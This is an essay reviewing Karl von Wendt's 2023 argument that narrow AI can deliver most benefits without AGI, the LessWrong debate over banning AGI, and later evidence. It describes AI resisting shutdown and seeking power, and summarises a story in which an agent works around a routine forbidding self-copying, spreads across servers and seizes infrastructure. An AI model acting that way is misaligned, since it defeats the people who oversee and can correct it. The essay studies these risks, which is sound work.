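# Karl von Wendt's "We don't need AGI for an amazing future" and its LessWrong critics

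## What does von Wendt propose, and what does he assume?

"We don't need AGI for an amazing future" is an essay by the German novelist Karl von Wendt. He argues that specialised AI systems could give humanity most of what it hopes for from AI, and that nobody should build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people know how to make it safe. He posted the essay on 4 May 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long debated the dangers of advanced AI, and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which is for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The LessWrong thread ran to 32 comments, including his own replies, and most of the other participants attacked the plan as unworkable.

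Narrow AI, which von Wendt also calls specialised AI, is AI designed for one kind of task. His usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can handle nearly any intellectual task, and von Wendt assumes it could also improve itself. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. Instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power, are goals that help achieve almost any other goal.

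Von Wendt earned a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several AI-related start-ups and writes novels about the risks of AI under the name Karl Olsberg, according to the biographical note in Reinhard Heil's interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024). His LessWrong profile also lists children's books and a German blog and video channel about AI risk. In *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* (2023), notes from the same spring as his essay, he says that he is not an expert in machine learning or alignment and that he focuses on explaining AI safety to outsiders.

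Two events that spring form the background to the essay. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Von Wendt signed it. He thought six months was nowhere near enough but better than racing ahead, and he hoped that the coordination a pause required would be a start. The second event was the interview in his notes, in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI excited him as a tool for humans to use. "Maybe we never build AGI but we just make humans super great," Altman said. Von Wendt ends his essay with that passage. In his notes he took it as a sign that OpenAI might stop short of AGI if someone convinced its leaders that building it would be suicidal.

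The Altman quotation supports von Wendt's case less than he wants. The tool people were using in Altman's "feedback loop" was a language model that answers questions on nearly anything, which is hardly narrow AI. Elsewhere in the same interview, Altman said that OpenAI was looking for the missing ideas that would extend the GPT approach to discovering new science.

### The argument

Von Wendt does not number his steps. In order, they are roughly these:

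1. An AGI could improve itself, and each improvement would help it make the next. Von Wendt takes this from the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the result an intelligence explosion. It ends in superintelligence.
2. Humans could not control such a system, and if it were misaligned the outcome would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe: the end of humanity, or of its prospects.
3. Nobody is likely to solve alignment before AGI becomes possible, which could happen within a few years.
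4. Narrow AI is not uncontrollable by default.
5. Many narrow systems, working with one another and with people, could achieve almost anything humanity wants from AI, new technologies and scientific advances included.

From the first three premises he concludes that nobody should build AGI until someone has solved alignment. He uses the other two to argue that we would lose less by waiting than people suppose, and that developers should meanwhile turn to narrow systems. He also believes that provably aligning a self-improving AGI is impossible, in theory and in practice, but he presents this as a hypothesis. His argument doesn't depend on it, since the third premise requires only that a solution come too late. In the thread he spoke of the next five to ten years.

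The fourth premise depends on an account of where dangerous goals come from, which von Wendt spelled out more fully for Heil. Suppose a system has a goal, whatever it is, and makes plans using a model of the world that includes itself. Being switched off or given a different goal would stop it from reaching the original one, so preventing either serves that goal. Gaining more power nearly always helps too. Planning is therefore enough to make a system try to preserve itself, even if nobody programmed it to. AlphaFold doesn't need a general world model that includes itself, so von Wendt thinks it will never seek power or try to preserve itself. In a footnote he allows an exception for specialised systems, such as military ones, that builders could train to do these things.

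For the fifth premise he relies mostly on the history of technology. He argues that a world full of single-purpose machines would look like magic to someone from the seventeenth century, even though a car cannot fly and a helicopter is a poor way to get to the supermarket. He sees no reason to think that specialised technology is near its limit, and he expects self-driving cars, automated production and cures for most diseases without AGI. This is an extrapolation, and AlphaFold is the only specialised AI system he names to support it.

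### What the three figures compare

The essay's three figures illustrate the argument and are not based on measurements. The first compares AGI with narrow AI on capability alone. AGI ranks higher because a self-improving system would combine the abilities of every narrow AI that people could ever develop, and would probably have additional abilities. In the second, von Wendt replaces capability with value for humanity and separates aligned from misaligned AGI. Above a certain level of intelligence, the expected value of misaligned AGI drops far below zero.

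The third figure, which matters most to his case, compares the combined value of many narrow systems with the value of AGI. A general system has to stay below the level at which it becomes uncontrollable, and that limits the good it can do. He argues that narrow systems have no such limit. Each can be superhuman at its own task, and he concludes that together they are worth more than the best AGI people could still control.

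This comparison has a gap. People with a controllable AGI could still use AlphaFold, and having both would be worth at least as much as having the narrow systems alone. Von Wendt's best answer is his later remark to Heil that nobody knows where the threshold lies. A developer therefore cannot plan to stop just short of it, and any benefits a general system adds come with some chance of crossing it.

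A little arithmetic makes it clearer what the fifth premise is for. (The formula and the numbers are illustrations, not von Wendt's.) Let *A* be the value of a future with aligned superintelligence, *M* the value of one with a misaligned superintelligence, *N* the value of a future without AGI, and *p* the probability that an AGI would turn out aligned. Building it is the better bet only if

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*M* > *N*, which is the same as *p* > (*N* − *M*) / (*A* − *M*).

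Suppose *A* is 10 and *M* is −100. Someone who expects humanity without AGI to perish sooner or later in some other disaster might set *N* at −80, and would then favour building AGI at any chance of alignment above 18 per cent. Someone who expects narrow AI to bring a good future might set *N* at 1, and would then want a chance above 92 per cent. Von Wendt opens his essay by describing the first kind of reader, who sees a choice between AGI with its risks and a stunted future that ends in an avoidable catastrophe. He wants to persuade that reader to raise *N*.

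Von Wendt concedes that an aligned superintelligence would be worth more than any collection of narrow systems, which would be "no match" for it, and that humanity might never get that extra value if it confined itself to narrow AI. He also accepts that developing many separate systems may be harder and cost more than developing one AGI that makes further improvements on its own. He acknowledges that narrow AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction or run a tyranny, that it could cause accidents, and that narrow systems might combine into something like an AGI.

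The last danger on his list is a slow systemic breakdown, for which he cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes a society that hands more and more decisions to systems pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them, companies raise profits by manipulating their customers, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society. The second half of the essay is more awkward for von Wendt than his brief mention suggests, because Christiano warns there of systems that seek influence for its own sake, and says the worry is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across a whole economy of interacting agents. Von Wendt can reply that Christiano means systems with a detailed understanding of the world, which von Wendt's proposal would forbid. He asks that no system "or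 set of systems" ever combine strategic self-awareness with the ability to make plans and act on them. For the rest he relies on regulation and on control over the people who build and use narrow AI, which he calls difficult enough but probably not impossible.

### Two claims, and which one he defends

In an early comment, HarrisonDurland complained that the essay didn't address the main objection of the readers it was trying to persuade, which was how anyone could permanently stop everybody from building AGI. In terms of the formula, this objection is about whether a future without AGI is possible at all, rather than about the size of *N*. Von Wendt agreed that he should have dealt with it in the essay. Another commenter thought he didn't need to, because he had answered a different objection that opponents of effective altruism often raise, and the feasibility of a ban was mostly a separate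 matter.

Von Wendt replied similarly to jbash, his most persistent critic. He wrote that he wanted to show that people wrongly equate a future without AGI with a bad or at least unremarkable one, not that preventing AGI is easy. jbash quickly gave way on that narrower claim, replying "I don't have so much of a problem with that part". But jbash expressed some regret at losing a favourite use of superintelligence, which was to let it take over the world and keep humans from making things worse.

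Von Wendt's essay also calls for a strategic shift in AI development, which raises the question of whether anyone can carry it out, so HarrisonDurland's complaint was fair. When pressed, von Wendt replied that a misaligned AGI kills everyone, so people must either solve alignment or not build AGI. If they cannot solve alignment, they must not build AGI, however impossible that looks. jbash added a third option, "Give up." Given his premises, von Wendt's argument correctly identifies what would avert the catastrophe, but it leaves open whether people can do it. He more or less granted this when he said that if the task really is impossible, humanity may as well try it and "die with dignity".

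One commenter misread von Wendt as wanting to stop all progress in AI capabilities, and recommended slowing it just enough for alignment research to finish first. Von Wendt replied that he fully supported slowing down, and solving alignment first if possible. He wanted to choose which capabilities to develop and to avoid others, such as strategic awareness.

That emphasis on particular capabilities is stronger in his conversation with Heil, which TATuP, a German journal of technology assessment, put online in March 2024. He makes much the same case, with AlphaFold as his favourite example: specialised systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems, and nobody really needs "Universalgenies" (all-round geniuses), however convenient and profitable they would be. But he now directly defines uncontrollable AI as AI that makes its own decisions and can counter or get around every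 measure people take to correct or stop it, either because it is cleverer than they are or because it has spread through their computer networks like a virus. Such a system need not match humans at everything. It might be unable to fry an egg and still be uncontrollable if it combined long-range planning with a superhuman talent for manipulating people or machines. At the time, he could still say that GPT-4 and Gemini made no such long-term plans.

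This is a better account of the risk than the essay's, and it blurs the essay's main distinction, because "general" and "uncontrollable" no longer mean the same thing. Von Wendt has also softened his condition for going ahead, which in 2023 was a provable solution to alignment. In 2024 he asks developers to hold off at least until people understand general AI better and know how to control it safely. He also wants research into what makes a system uncontrollable, so that governments and companies can draw red lines that no sane person would cross.

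### The premises his critics shared

The thread was less divided about the danger than its tone suggests. Critics mostly accepted that a misaligned superintelligence would be disastrous and that alignment was in poor shape. jbash said things were not "looking remotely good" and favoured buying time. A commenter who called superintelligence inevitable still thought a ten-year pause wise. But jbash also placed some hope in physical limits on intelligence, and a little in the chance that a self-improving system would not feel like doing anything very bad, which amounts to a doubt about the second premise.

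Three and a half years of evidence now bear on the third premise, that alignment will not arrive in time. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in detail in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its systems were safe enough. Its claims include that severe, pervasive misalignment which the company has failed to notice is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knows about is low. The company also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

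METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing.

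None of this overturns the third premise. Von Wendt asked for a provable way to align a self-improving AGI, and even a fully convincing case that today's models are probably safe would not provide one. Anthropic makes a probabilistic argument about particular models. Its first claim is that those models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which could stop being true as models grow stronger. However, Anthropic's case does not support von Wendt's stronger hypothesis that alignment is impossible, and it has little bearing on the second premise, which concerns self-improving systems far more powerful than people.

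The essay scored 57 points on the EA Forum, compared with 21 on LessWrong. Its only substantive reply on the EA Forum was a warm one from Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who posts as geoffreymiller. He regretted the "weirdly hostile" reception on LessWrong and compared AGI to stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell but are especially likely to turn into cancers that kill the whole body. Evolution has reduced this risk by making most cells specialise early, as neurons, blood cells or bone, and limiting how far they can go on dividing. Specialised cells are more useful in their roles and much less likely to become cancerous. Miller puts the number of cells in an adult body at more than 30 trillion, of which only about 200,000 are stem cells, or one for every 150 million specialised cells. He would keep the share of general systems in AI closer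 to zero until people have a much better idea of what they are doing, because evolution had hundreds of millions of generations to get its ratio right. He also pursues this line of thought in his essay *Biomimetic alignment* (2023).

Von Wendt thanked him and called the comparison very interesting. It illustrates the fourth premise well, but an analogy cannot show that narrow AI would be as safe as a bone cell. Part of the comparison also supports the opposite conclusion, since a body grows its specialised cells from general ones and must keep some general cells in reserve.

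## Can narrow AI deliver the benefits and stay narrow?

Von Wendt's fifth premise, that narrow systems could achieve almost anything people want from AI, relies heavily on AlphaFold, and several research teams have now measured AlphaFold's effect on biology. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does or to design a drug that binds to it. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers had determined the shapes of about 130,000 proteins this way. In July 2021 they gained access to hundreds of thousands of shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2, and Google DeepMind's free database has since grown to more than 200 million.

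Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, treated the release as a natural experiment. They studied about 570,000 well-catalogued proteins, only 8 per cent of which already had an experimental structure. The predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins then grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on the others. As a measure of early drug research, they counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, and found no shift towards the newly predicted proteins in the three years after the release. These data are noisy, though, and leave out tests that drug companies never publish. Laboratories also kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before. Scientists seem to use a prediction as a starting point for their own experimental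 work.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found a larger effect among AlphaFold users. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 per cent more experimental structures than a baseline in structural biology, but published only 2.5 per cent more papers. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's result, since keen users can submit more while the field's total stays flat. The larger effect may also partly reflect who chose to adopt AlphaFold, though the study tried to correct for this by matching researchers on their earlier records. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which published it, kept full control of the method and the report.

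Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold draws biologists into unexplored territory. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experimental work rose by 41 per cent for proteins with full, usable predictions, but shifted towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. Both findings may be right, because Mohnen and Gans compare proteins with better and worse predictions, while Sun, Choi and Yin follow the whole field over time.

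AI offers a more direct benefit in breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance.

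These are real gains, but they fall well short of the "cures for most diseases" that von Wendt expects. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AI can enable progress on a bottleneck if the problem is clearly defined and the data already exist. Protein folding met both conditions unusually well, but developing a drug involves many further problems, some of which meet neither. A general system wouldn't necessarily solve those quickly either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might progress beyond human level, points out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for the results of physical experiments. AlphaFold's slow effect on medicine is therefore weak evidence that medicine needs AGI.

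### The bitter lesson

One commenter wrote that general AI systems repeatedly beat narrow ones as problems get more complex and compute grows, and thought this history counted against von Wendt's view.

The best-known argument of this kind is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) finds researchers repeating the same mistake over 70 years. They build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first but later holds them back, while someone else succeeds with a general method that can use more computation. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, once researchers combined it with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built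 on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

Sutton, however, is writing about general *methods*, not the general *systems* the commenter has in mind. The chess and Go programs in his examples, including the one that beat Kasparov, were narrow in von Wendt's sense. A developer can fully accept the bitter lesson, train a network on protein data with as much compute as they can buy, and still end up with a narrow system that predicts proteins. Sutton does end by saying he wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", which is closer to the commenter's view. But that is a goal for the field, and his examples don't show that only a general agent can reach superhuman performance at a given task.

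The history also supports Sutton less clearly than he suggests. Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert outsider with an interest in the field, points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. AlphaZero later taught itself chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone, which supports Sutton's claim about what is "ultimately" most effective. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who attributes the rapid progress on protein folding and some other scientific problems to combining machine learning with knowledge of the field. Von Wendt was thinking of the next five to ten years, and in that time a specialised system with built-in knowledge may well be the best available.

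The commenter's claim holds up better as a forecast of events after 2023. Genewein and colleagues credit today's frontier AI with proving that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and with proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Their other examples include the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

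In mathematics, then, general models produced these results before narrow ones did. Von Wendt's 2023 claim that AlphaFold was worth much more to humanity than the language models getting all the attention is now harder to defend. His argument can still hold, because he had conceded that AGI could do more, and a future without these proofs could still be amazing. It is also unclear how far the mathematical results carry over to other fields. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that large language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions. They favor training small specialist models and cite AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad-level geometry problems by pairing a learned model with a program for symbolic deduction.

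Much of the recent success also depends on narrow tools. Lean can check a proof but can't identify which theorem is worth proving. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI to break a complex problem into parts and pass some of them to code interpreters or simulators, which are more precise. This division of labour is awkward for von Wendt because he wants to do without the general model, which chooses what to try, and keep only the specialised tools that make the results reliable. People or specialised search programs would have to make those choices instead.

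### When a single system learns to plan

Even if narrow systems are useful enough, they also have to remain safe. One risk is that a single system built for one job could acquire the world model and planning ability that von Wendt fears.

In a 2022 introduction to AI risk for scientists and politicians, he had explained why this would take much less than general intelligence. He described a conflict between people and an AI system as a game in which the system pursues some state of the world, people try to correct it or switch it off, and the system wins if it reaches that state anyway. To play, it must compare the present state of the world with its goal, choose actions, carry them out and adapt its plan to the results. It must also recognise that it is part of the plan. Von Wendt calls this "strategic awareness", a term he takes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and stresses that it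 requires no consciousness or feelings. Skill at manipulating people, which he later stressed to Heil, also matters in this game, and he thought recommendation engines and chatbots already showed it in rudimentary form.

A recommendation engine is a narrow system, so the example counts against the post's claim that dangerous goals are a side effect of general intelligence. On the 2022 account, danger depends less on how many tasks a system can do than on whether those tasks involve people and long plans. AlphaFold's task involves neither. A system built only to run political campaigns or break into computer networks would also be narrow, but it would need many of the skills that win von Wendt's game to do its job superbly. The post's footnote about military systems makes an exception for systems whose builders train them to seek power, but it doesn't cover systems that learn to seek power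 because their ordinary job rewards it.

Self-driving cars, which von Wendt lists among the benefits, fall somewhere in between. The software has to plan and to represent the car's own place in traffic. Von Wendt later argued to Heil that a planner whose model of the world includes itself has a reason to avoid shutdown. Presumably the car is safe because its model covers roads and pedestrians but not the engineers who might replace its software. How much the model covers is a matter of degree, and someone would have to keep checking it as the software improved.

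Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reach much the same position in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They use autonomous driving as an example of a narrow agent, and think people might operate such agents safely if the agents' capabilities are limited enough. They would also restrict an agent's actions to its own field, and they warn that some risk remains and that narrow systems could collude. They say developers can make a system narrow by training it on limited data for one task, or by distilling it from a generalist model, which means training a smaller model to reproduce part of what the larger one does. The second method brings back the difficulty with Miller's comparison to stem cells, because developers need a general model before they can make the safe, narrow one.

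### When specialists join together

jbash thought that narrow AI and AGI were too close to separate. As "king of the world", jbash would discourage large-scale work on both, especially with opaque techniques such as machine learning. Narrow systems could become parts or tools of a general agent, and people who build the one acquire the equipment and expertise to build the other. It would therefore be extremely difficult to suppress AGI without suppressing narrow AI too. Permitting narrow AI would make enforcement harder, since somebody would have to tell the two apart. jbash also considered many narrow systems too dangerous in human hands, and listed some that deserved a ban anyway, among them recommendation systems that maximise engagement, software that tracks people in public places and anything that adapts its arguments to persuade people to buy or believe something.

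Von Wendt agreed with most of jbash's decisions and accepted that narrow AI could turn into AGI, but he still saw "a lot of beneficial potential in narrow AI, IF we're cautious enough". In his 2022 introduction, he had observed that developers can train the same basic neural network architecture for very different purposes, which supports one of jbash's points. Even so, an inspector could easily tell a model trained only on protein structures from one trained on most of the internet. The problem jbash raises is much more serious for systems between these extremes, such as a coding assistant, which has a specialised purpose but can help build almost any kind of software, including better AI.

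*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia et al., 2023), published a month after the post, imagines how specialist AI agents might go wrong together. In the story, open-source developers build thousands of agents for jobs such as accounting, teaching and financial advice. Each agent does its job better than a general-purpose agent, and the agents do better still when they work together. "Router" agents pass requests to the right specialist, and marketplaces give tasks to the cheapest bidder.

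One group of developers then connects an experimental agent that rewrites its own instructions to raise its scores on a set of benchmarks. A routine they included stops it from running copies of itself. The agent treats the resulting error as a bug, finds a workaround with the help of an outside language model, and spreads to other servers. People delete the copies that are easiest to find, which leaves the most elusive ones to multiply. Eventually one agent controls most of the world's technical infrastructure, and much of the public is grateful to it for restoring order.

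The story is presented as an illustration, not a prediction, with the caveat that this kind of self-improvement might fail or be easier to control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, liked the story but commented that open-source models were not yet smart enough to start such a process, and von Wendt agreed. The story is also not quite about narrow AI, because each specialist runs on a language model, which is already fairly general. The network causes no catastrophe until somebody adds an agent that can use all of it to pursue a goal, which is jbash's worry about parts and tools. Connecting AlphaFold to a mammogram reader would not produce the same result.

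Real groups of AI agents in 2026 resemble the story in this respect. Genewein and colleagues write that the agents' specialisation is often superficial, because the "specialists" are a single general model with different instructions, and that the groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from dividing expertise. Belova and colleagues propose something closer to von Wendt's network, mainly to save energy and improve reasoning. A small general-purpose model would break up a question about a new medicine, send the parts to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and combine their answers. They write that people could "asymptotically approach the breadth of AGI" by adding more specialists.

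Von Wendt says that narrow systems "interacting with each other and with humans" could achieve almost anything for us, but also that no set of systems should combine strategic awareness with agentic planning. These positions are compatible only if people coordinate the systems. Someone has to decide that a disease needs a new drug, choose which systems to use and notice when their answers disagree. If a machine does all this for any goal a user gives it, the network as a whole is general, even if its parts are narrow. If people do it, the network stays safe in von Wendt's sense but can't work faster than they can direct it. He partly acknowledges this when he writes that narrow AI mostly works only in combination with humans. Anyone who wants the benefits sooner therefore has a reason to automate the coordination.

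### When users want an agent

People had been arguing about that temptation for a decade before the post. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build advanced AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. The essayist Gwern Branwen answered in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. He argued that people would pay more for a system that didn't wait for them to approve every step, and that a system that could choose its own actions, including what data to learn from, would also become more intelligent. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a future of many limited AI services that together could do whatever a general agent could. Von Wendt's network resembles Drexler's services, and Branwen's objection applies to both.

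Recent experience mostly supports Branwen's view. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model a lasting memory, a schedule, messaging channels and the ability to run other software. With these additions, the model can perform actions it could previously only describe. Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligent system could in theory answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. But human feedback is slow and expensive, and they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents.

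Bengio and colleagues try to resist this pressure differently from von Wendt. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be general, with knowledge of every subject, but would not be an agent. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would take a question and a possible answer and calculate how probable the answer is, given those theories. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world, and that removing any one of these prevents most ways of losing control. Von Wendt limits intelligence to one field, whereas Scientist AI would have no goals and, as a further precaution, could do nothing except calculate probabilities.

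If this worked, people could have a system that understood all of science without the instrumental goals von Wendt fears, which would undercut his reason for giving up generality. Whether it would work is unsettled. Genewein and colleagues warn that a system that aims only to predict accurately may still have an incentive to make the world, or its users' questions, more predictable. Bengio and colleagues address part of this problem by asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence.

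Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a simpler problem. A user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer with ordinary software and reporting the results back to it. That agent would have all of Scientist AI's knowledge to draw on. They would use a second copy of the system to block dangerous answers, and they say that laws and treaties would be necessary too. Von Wendt's narrow systems have an advantage here that he doesn't mention in the post, because AlphaFold in the same loop would only produce more predictions about proteins.

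## Could a ban on AGI last?

HarrisonDurland, who had complained that von Wendt's essay ignored the feasibility of a ban, asked how anyone could stop "100.0% of people" from building AGI this century, let alone later. Over the next 200 years, one person who refused to take orders could break a ban. Rival states might have no way to check on one another, and companies would look for loopholes in any red line. HarrisonDurland thought such a future seemed fairly implausible, but didn't say a ban was impossible. The commenter who thought the essay was answering a different question had a point, because a future without AGI could be wonderful even if nobody can bring it about. But von Wendt also recommends holding off from AGI, and that advice is worth little if people can follow it for only a few months.

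jbash was blunter: "It definitely can't be done." In jbash's view, nobody could prevent AGI permanently without killing every human being, or prevent it for long enough to matter to civilisation without destroying civilisation. Everybody should try to slow it down, but the most they could gain was probably less than ten years. jbash also objected to the word "we" in such proposals, which suggests that humanity has a single will.

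Trying too hard to enforce a ban could also do harm. A state could make it inconvenient to assemble a cluster of 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI, but to control what every individual does with a gaming computer, it would have to watch everybody. jbash thought that such a regime would make people miserable while it lasted, and that whatever AGI escaped when the regime failed might have particularly nasty goals, which could cause vast suffering instead of extinction. jbash doesn't explain why the goals would be worse, but perhaps people building AGI in secret would pay less attention to safety. jbash also feared that governments with a ban in place would consider the problem solved and neglect research into making AGI behave well. That could happen, though a ban might equally draw attention to this research as the only legal way of ever getting AGI.

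Von Wendt was willing to accept a temporary ban. When jbash remarked that even 1,000 years would be just a delay, he replied "Fine. I'll take it", and he considered even ten years significant. He hoped that most people would come to see that building a misaligned AGI is plainly stupid, like eating unknown mushrooms or climbing into a tiger's cage, and that restrictions on compute could hold back the rest for a while. jbash answered that some people do eat unknown mushrooms, but everybody else survives. The danger of a mushroom is also familiar and falls on the person who eats it. Most people understand climate change too, yet governments have negotiated for about 30 years and missed targets that were probably inadequate anyway. They failed even though climate rules can work without perfect compliance.

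When von Wendt asked for an alternative, jbash imagined being "king of the world". jbash would start by banning harmful applications of AI, which are easy to see, to make developing AI less profitable. jbash would also put a lot of public money into research on more transparent systems and reliable behaviour, and share the results more openly than most people on LessWrong would like. jbash would almost certainly ban the largest clusters of AI chips and put some controls on smaller ones, but was unsure where to set the limits. The plan would not require perfect enforcement, and jbash would stop tightening the rules before they caused "horrible pain". jbash hoped this would gain a few extra years and, with tremendous luck, a breakthrough in safety.

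Von Wendt agreed with most of this and said he would vote for jbash as king. Both would restrict large amounts of compute and tolerate some rule-breaking. Von Wendt wants ten years, which is about the most jbash thinks possible. They disagreed about narrow AI, which jbash would also discourage. jbash also doubted that any real political system would adopt the programme in time. Von Wendt conceded that his hopes for restricting compute and for sensible laboratory leaders didn't look very promising.

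### What a permanent ban would take

The commenter who called superintelligence inevitable but favoured a ten-year pause thought the groups currently able to build it could probably coordinate because there were so few of them. But a permanent ban, in the commenter's view, would mean returning computers to the level of the 1970s and enforcing that limit worldwide, including on any technology that might help somebody build a modern chip factory in secret. It would also mean policing space, because colonists around another star could build a superintelligence that came back and killed everyone.

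The remark about the 1970s is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. Cogliati (2025) tried to work out what hardware would be too weak for an AGI that could escape human control, and suggested limiting consumer computers to about 512 kilobytes of memory and one or two floppy disk drives, roughly a home computer of the mid-1980s. He would allow a gigabyte of memory to people who accepted restrictions on the software they ran. But these limits are meant to make AGI physically impossible even for someone determined to build it. A ban that only has to make the attempt difficult, expensive and likely to attract attention could allow much better computers.

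Von Wendt replied that he didn't expect regulation alone to solve the problem, least of all in outer space. He thought that by the time people could settle other star systems, they would either have solved alignment or learned that it was impossible. If they had learned it was impossible, he thought the danger would be common knowledge, meaning that everyone would know it, know that the others knew it, and so on.

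Von Wendt asked his critics to imagine that someone finds a way to make an uncontainable black hole for $10 million. He thought nobody could prevent this forever, but that the best defence would be to make it clear to everyone that it was suicidal. The only alternatives he could see were to kill everyone else or lock them up. One commenter was sure that some people would gladly pay $10 million to end the world, or would use the black hole for blackmail until somebody called their bluff. Von Wendt admitted that this might be right, but still saw no better option.

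There is a precedent for the commenter's view. In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that expected an apocalypse, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo. The attack failed partly because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. More than a million people have $10 million, so a defence that relies on all of them being sane would not last long. It works much better if only a few organisations can afford the device. The comparison also makes von Wendt's position look stronger than it is, because everyone knows what the black hole will do, whereas somebody who builds AGI may sincerely believe it will turn out well.

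One participant proposed accepting the surveillance that jbash feared and making it mutual. Anyone could see through anyone else's eyes, use any camera, microphone or drone, and replay earlier events. The commenter argued that losing privacy does harm mainly when only some people can watch. Under mutual surveillance, nobody could build AGI unseen, and people could earn rewards for spotting wrongdoing. Some privacy might return later. For example, only strangers on the other side of the world might be able to check what happened in someone's bedroom.

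Mutual surveillance would deal with one of jbash's worries, a state that watches its citizens while hiding its own activities. Von Wendt found the idea interesting but doubted that rulers would agree to it. Xi or Putin would love to read their people's minds, he wrote, but would never let the people read theirs, and powerful people might learn to fake their thoughts. A government that opted out could build AGI in secret while everyone else was watched, so mutual surveillance needs the same worldwide agreement as the ban it is supposed to enforce.

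### Years multiplied by actors

The participants were mostly arguing about different lengths of time and different numbers of possible builders. An illustration with invented numbers makes this clearer. Suppose that, under a ban, every actor capable of building AGI has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. An actor might be a company, a government or a rich individual. With *n* actors over *t* years, the chance that nobody builds AGI is 0.999 raised to the power *nt*:

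| Length of ban | 5 capable actors | 100 capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 95% | 37% |
| 200 years | 37% | about 2 in a billion |

In this calculation, the risk depends only on the number of actors multiplied by the number of years, so five actors over 200 years are as dangerous as 100 actors over ten. For a ban on five actors to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, each actor's yearly chance of breaking it can be no more than about 1 in 475. With 100 actors over 200 years, the limit is about 1 in 190,000. Von Wendt can therefore be right that a ban can last ten years, and HarrisonDurland right that it can't last 200, without either being wrong about human nature.

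The number in the table is tiny largely because the calculation treats the actors as independent. But a single treaty, frightening accident or scientific discovery could change everybody's behaviour at once. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the danger became so obvious that nobody ever tried to build AGI, the ban would have at least a 10 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, however many actors there were. Shared influences can also weaken a ban, since one government's suspected cheating may start others racing.

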